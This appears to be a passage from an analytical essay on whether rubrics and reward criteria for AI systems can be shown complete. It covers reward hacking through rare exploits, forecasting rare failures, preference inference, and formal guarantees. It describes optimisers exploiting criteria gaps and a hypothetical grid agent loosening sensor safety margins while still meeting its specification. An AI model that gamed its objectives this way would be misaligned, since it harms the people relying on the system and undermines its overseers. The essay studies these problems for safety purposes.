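(1 − 1/1,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

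So the rubric passes about three times in four. A search that tries 5,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score will find an exploit with probability

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

The test will probably miss the gap in the criteria, but the optimiser will almost certainly exploit it, because an answer that is very rare among all answers can still be the usual result of a search for the highest score.

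| Share of answers that exploit the gap | Random sample of 300 misses it | Search over 5,000 finds it | Search over 5 million finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% | 0.5% | 99% |

These figures treat the search as random guessing. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common as it goes, so it can reach an exploit in far fewer attempts.

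A clean sample supports a limited claim. If the judge finds no fault in 3,000 random answers, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 has a fault the judge would recognise. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that behavioural tests can find failures and put an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves under the test conditions, but do not measure what it does under other conditions.

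Widespread use creates a similar problem even without a search. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

Nayebi argues that when a task has very many possible situations, any finite sample will include too few of the rare and high-stakes ones, so people should concentrate on the parts where failure matters most. Suppose the exploits all occur in questions about combining drugs, which make up a tenth of the total. If the developer draws all 300 answers from that tenth, where one in 100 is an exploit, the chance of missing them all falls from 74 to 5 per cent, but the developer would have to suspect drug combinations beforehand to choose that sample.

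Another approach is to forecast rare failures from common ones. For each query, Jones and colleagues estimate the chance that the model will produce a particular kind of bad output, even if it has never done so. They can calculate very small chances from the probabilities that the model gives to each word. They then look at how the highest chance grows as the number of queries increases.

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing the bad output, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁶ chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The method assumes it will fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 4.5 at 10,000 and about 3.4 at 100,000. The most dangerous of those 100,000 queries would then produce the bad output about once in 2,400 attempts.

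Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result from 90,000. Their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the figure was 72 per cent, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The method assumes that the test queries resemble those in real use. It also needs a definition of the bad output, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. It can therefore estimate how often a known fault will occur, but it can't reveal an aim that nobody has thought of.

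The most direct response is to test the criteria with an optimiser at least as strong as the one that will later use them, and have independent judges read its highest-scoring answers. The test then searches for high scores, as the later optimiser will, instead of sampling answers at random. It can still miss flaws, because an equally strong optimiser of another kind may search elsewhere, as the new agent did in NetHack. Developers of the most capable system also have no stronger system to test it with. If the system can act in the world, a thorough search for harmful exploits is itself dangerous, so developers would have to run the search in a simulation, which may lack the exploits available outside it.

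Developers can instead restrict the system, by keeping the trained policy close to the model it started from or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues point out that both methods limit how much the system learns about its environment and how much it can achieve. Developers also usually freeze a model's parameters before release, which ends the search carried out in training. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether a frozen system might still behave as if it were pursuing an objective.

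They find it more promising to keep updating the objective while the system works. The designer could correct the system as it acts, and the system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. This is a sensible way to handle incomplete criteria, but it does not show beforehand that the criteria are complete.

### What people's choices reveal

Suppose raters keep choosing the longer of two medical answers, although the rubric gives no marks for length. The rubric may lack a criterion, or the raters may mistake length for quality. Their choices fit both explanations, so the developer can't use them to test the rubric without assuming something about how people make mistakes.

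Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a very general version of this. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

π = p(R).

For example, Ann can either exercise or watch television each evening, and she always watches television. The table gives four explanations that each predict her behaviour perfectly.

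| Explanation | Value of television | Value of exercise | How Ann chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the more valuable option |
| She is perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the less valuable option |
| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit |
| She gives in to temptation | 1 | 2 | Overrates whatever is pleasant now |

An assistant that believed the first explanation would find Ann another series to watch. One that believed the second or fourth would encourage her to exercise, and one that believed the third would have no reason to do either.

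Watching Ann in other situations may not show which explanation is right. Whatever she does next, she could have wanted it, as in the first explanation, or wanted the opposite, as in the second. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. If we reverse the signs of all a person's values and also reverse how the person chooses, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few symbols. Simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

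They also argue that the first three explanations are simpler than the sensible one, because a program can build them directly from Ann's behaviour, while the sensible one has to describe her biases in detail. For instance, people asked to price goods give higher or lower figures depending on irrelevant numbers they have just seen, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

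This part of the case is less secure than the rest, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. The sensible explanation is complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that produces the behaviour might be one that describes the person's wants and biases. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the reversed explanation is still almost as simple as the sensible one.

Their own reply is that people can judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. A few of these assumptions can rule out many explanations. Suppose people's calm statements about their regrets are usually true, and Ann says every morning that she wishes she had exercised. That counts against the first and third explanations. If we also assume that people usually take the better option when the choice is easy, and Ann picks £10 over £5,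 the second looks unlikely too, which leaves temptation as the only likely explanation.

Behaviour can't confirm these assumptions, though, since a perverse Ann might also say the opposite of what she means. People also don't entirely agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

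Later research has worked out how much particular assumptions narrow the possible rewards. *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) describes two ways to narrow them, which are to observe the same person in several environments or to assume something about the form of the reward. As an example of the first method, someone who always visits the nearest café may like it or may just be lazy, and seeing where they go after moving to another street would help to show which. Both methods help most when researchers already have a good model of how the person chooses.

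Economists have the same difficulty when they infer preferences from a series of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in the standard model, the frequencies of two actions reveal only the difference between their values:

log(frequency of A / frequency of B) = value of A − value of B.

If someone picks A three times as often as B, A is worth about 1.1 more, but both might be excellent or both terrible. These values also combine immediate reward with expectations about the future, and researchers need further assumptions to separate the two. Economists and AI researchers make different assumptions because their goals differ.

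In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) determine exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They add that no simple model can fully capture how preferences lead to behaviour.

A companion paper, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), considers people whose patience depends on when they choose. Such a person may prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days. Their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the right policy, let alone the reward.

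Many developers learn rewards with the Bradley–Terry model and may not notice that it assumes raters err at random, and mostly when two answers are close. If raters consistently overrate long answers, the resulting reward model favors length as if the raters' preference for it were not an error. A developer who then compares a rubric with that reward model may add a criterion for length and make the rubric worse.

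### Aims that are not settled

The discussion so far has assumed that the developers have definite aims for the criteria to match. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values do not provide a single fixed target, since they differ between people, conflict within one person and change over time, partly because of AI systems. If five developers disagree about whether a chatbot should volunteer survival rates to a patient, no rubric can match all their aims, however long it is.

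Changing preferences add a difficulty that more information about the present can't remove. An exercise programme may lead someone to enjoy running, and a feed may lead someone to enjoy conspiracy theories. Both people are happier with the result than they would have expected, but many of us would trust the runner's later preference and the feed user's earlier one.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes two cases of this kind whose formal descriptions are identical, so no rule applied to the descriptions can give the intuitively right answer in both. The paper acknowledges that one could argue the descriptions leave out whatever makes the cases different. A developer who took that view would again have to look for a missing criterion.

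Developers can still test criteria on cases where they all agree. If every developer prefers answer B to answer A, but the rubric scores A as high as B or higher, the rubric is faulty. The original medical rubric fails this test because all five would reject the false sentence about alcohol, even though they disagree about survival rates. The test can't be used on disputed cases, and it covers fewer cases as more people join the panel.

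To cover more, people would have to reach agreement first, which can be expensive. Nayebi studies N participants, human or AI, who must agree to within ε about how well a system does on each of M objectives. In the hardest cases, the information they have to exchange grows at least in proportion to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

Going from 10 participants to 100 makes the minimum 100 times as large, even if everyone is perfectly rational. Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a small list of values for AI systems. That is reasonable advice, but people who follow it give up on complete criteria, because they choose to leave some aims off the list.

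Others propose that people should agree on a fair process for choosing principles, rather than on the values themselves. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that people then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

Changes of mind also make it harder to tell when a test has refuted the criteria. After any bad outcome, a developer can say that it went against what they had wanted all along. Großmann compares this to judging negligence by hindsight and argues that people should set the standard in advance.

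Applied strictly, this would exclude aims that developers recognise only when they see an outcome, and those are often the aims a test needs to find. It is fairer to ask whether the developers would have rejected the outcome if they had seen it when they wrote the criteria. They can partly answer this by recording their verdicts on a varied set of examples at the start and judging the same examples again later. If their verdicts change, their aims have probably changed. If their verdicts stay the same but they reject a new kind of answer, the criteria more likely had a gap.

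### Where a guarantee is possible

Developers can prove completeness for some narrow tasks. A robot that either cleans or doesn't clean each of three rooms can produce only eight results, which form 28 pairs. The owner can compare the results in every pair and check that the score ranks them the same way. This proves the criteria are complete if the owner has settled preferences and cares only about which rooms are clean. With 20 rooms, there are over a million results and about 550 billion pairs, too many for the owner to compare. An answer of 1,000 word pieces, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible versions.

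Developers can avoid checking every case if they know all the features that matter. The short exam for robots on the island relies on this knowledge, so its guarantee fails if the owner cares about nests and nobody has defined them as a feature. For a general-purpose system, developers who knew all the relevant features would already have the complete list that the test is supposed to confirm.

A guarantee is also possible when a computer can check every output against a known right answer, as with a program that finds the largest number in a list. Most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, and some effects of its replies appear only after the conversation ends.

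*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues from a classic theorem about computer programs that no check can always give a correct answer over an unlimited range of situations. Checking a limited range may succeed, but the result doesn't apply outside that range.

Such theorems concern a different task from testing completeness. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) is about whether a checker can tell which programs obey a known rule. Its limit applies to checkers that must always give the right answer. A checker that approves only programs it can prove safe, and rejects the rest, can still be useful. But no checker of this kind, however good, would reveal that the rule left something out.

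Guaranteed Safe AI is a proposal to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a program that proves that a system meets the specification. Großmann notes that its guarantees depend on the specification and the world model being right. If the specification for a power grid limits outages but omits the safety margins on sensors, an agent that loosens those margins can still be correctly proved to meet the specification.

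Developers who need a guarantee can narrow the system's task until one of these conditions holds. Großmann accepts that narrow targets, such as restricting an agent to approved actions, may be achievable. For example, a shop could limit its assistant to looking up orders, refunding up to £50 and passing customers to staff. Its managers could then go through every kind of action the assistant can take and decide when each is acceptable. They could not do the same for everything it might write to customers unless they also restricted it to a fixed set of replies.
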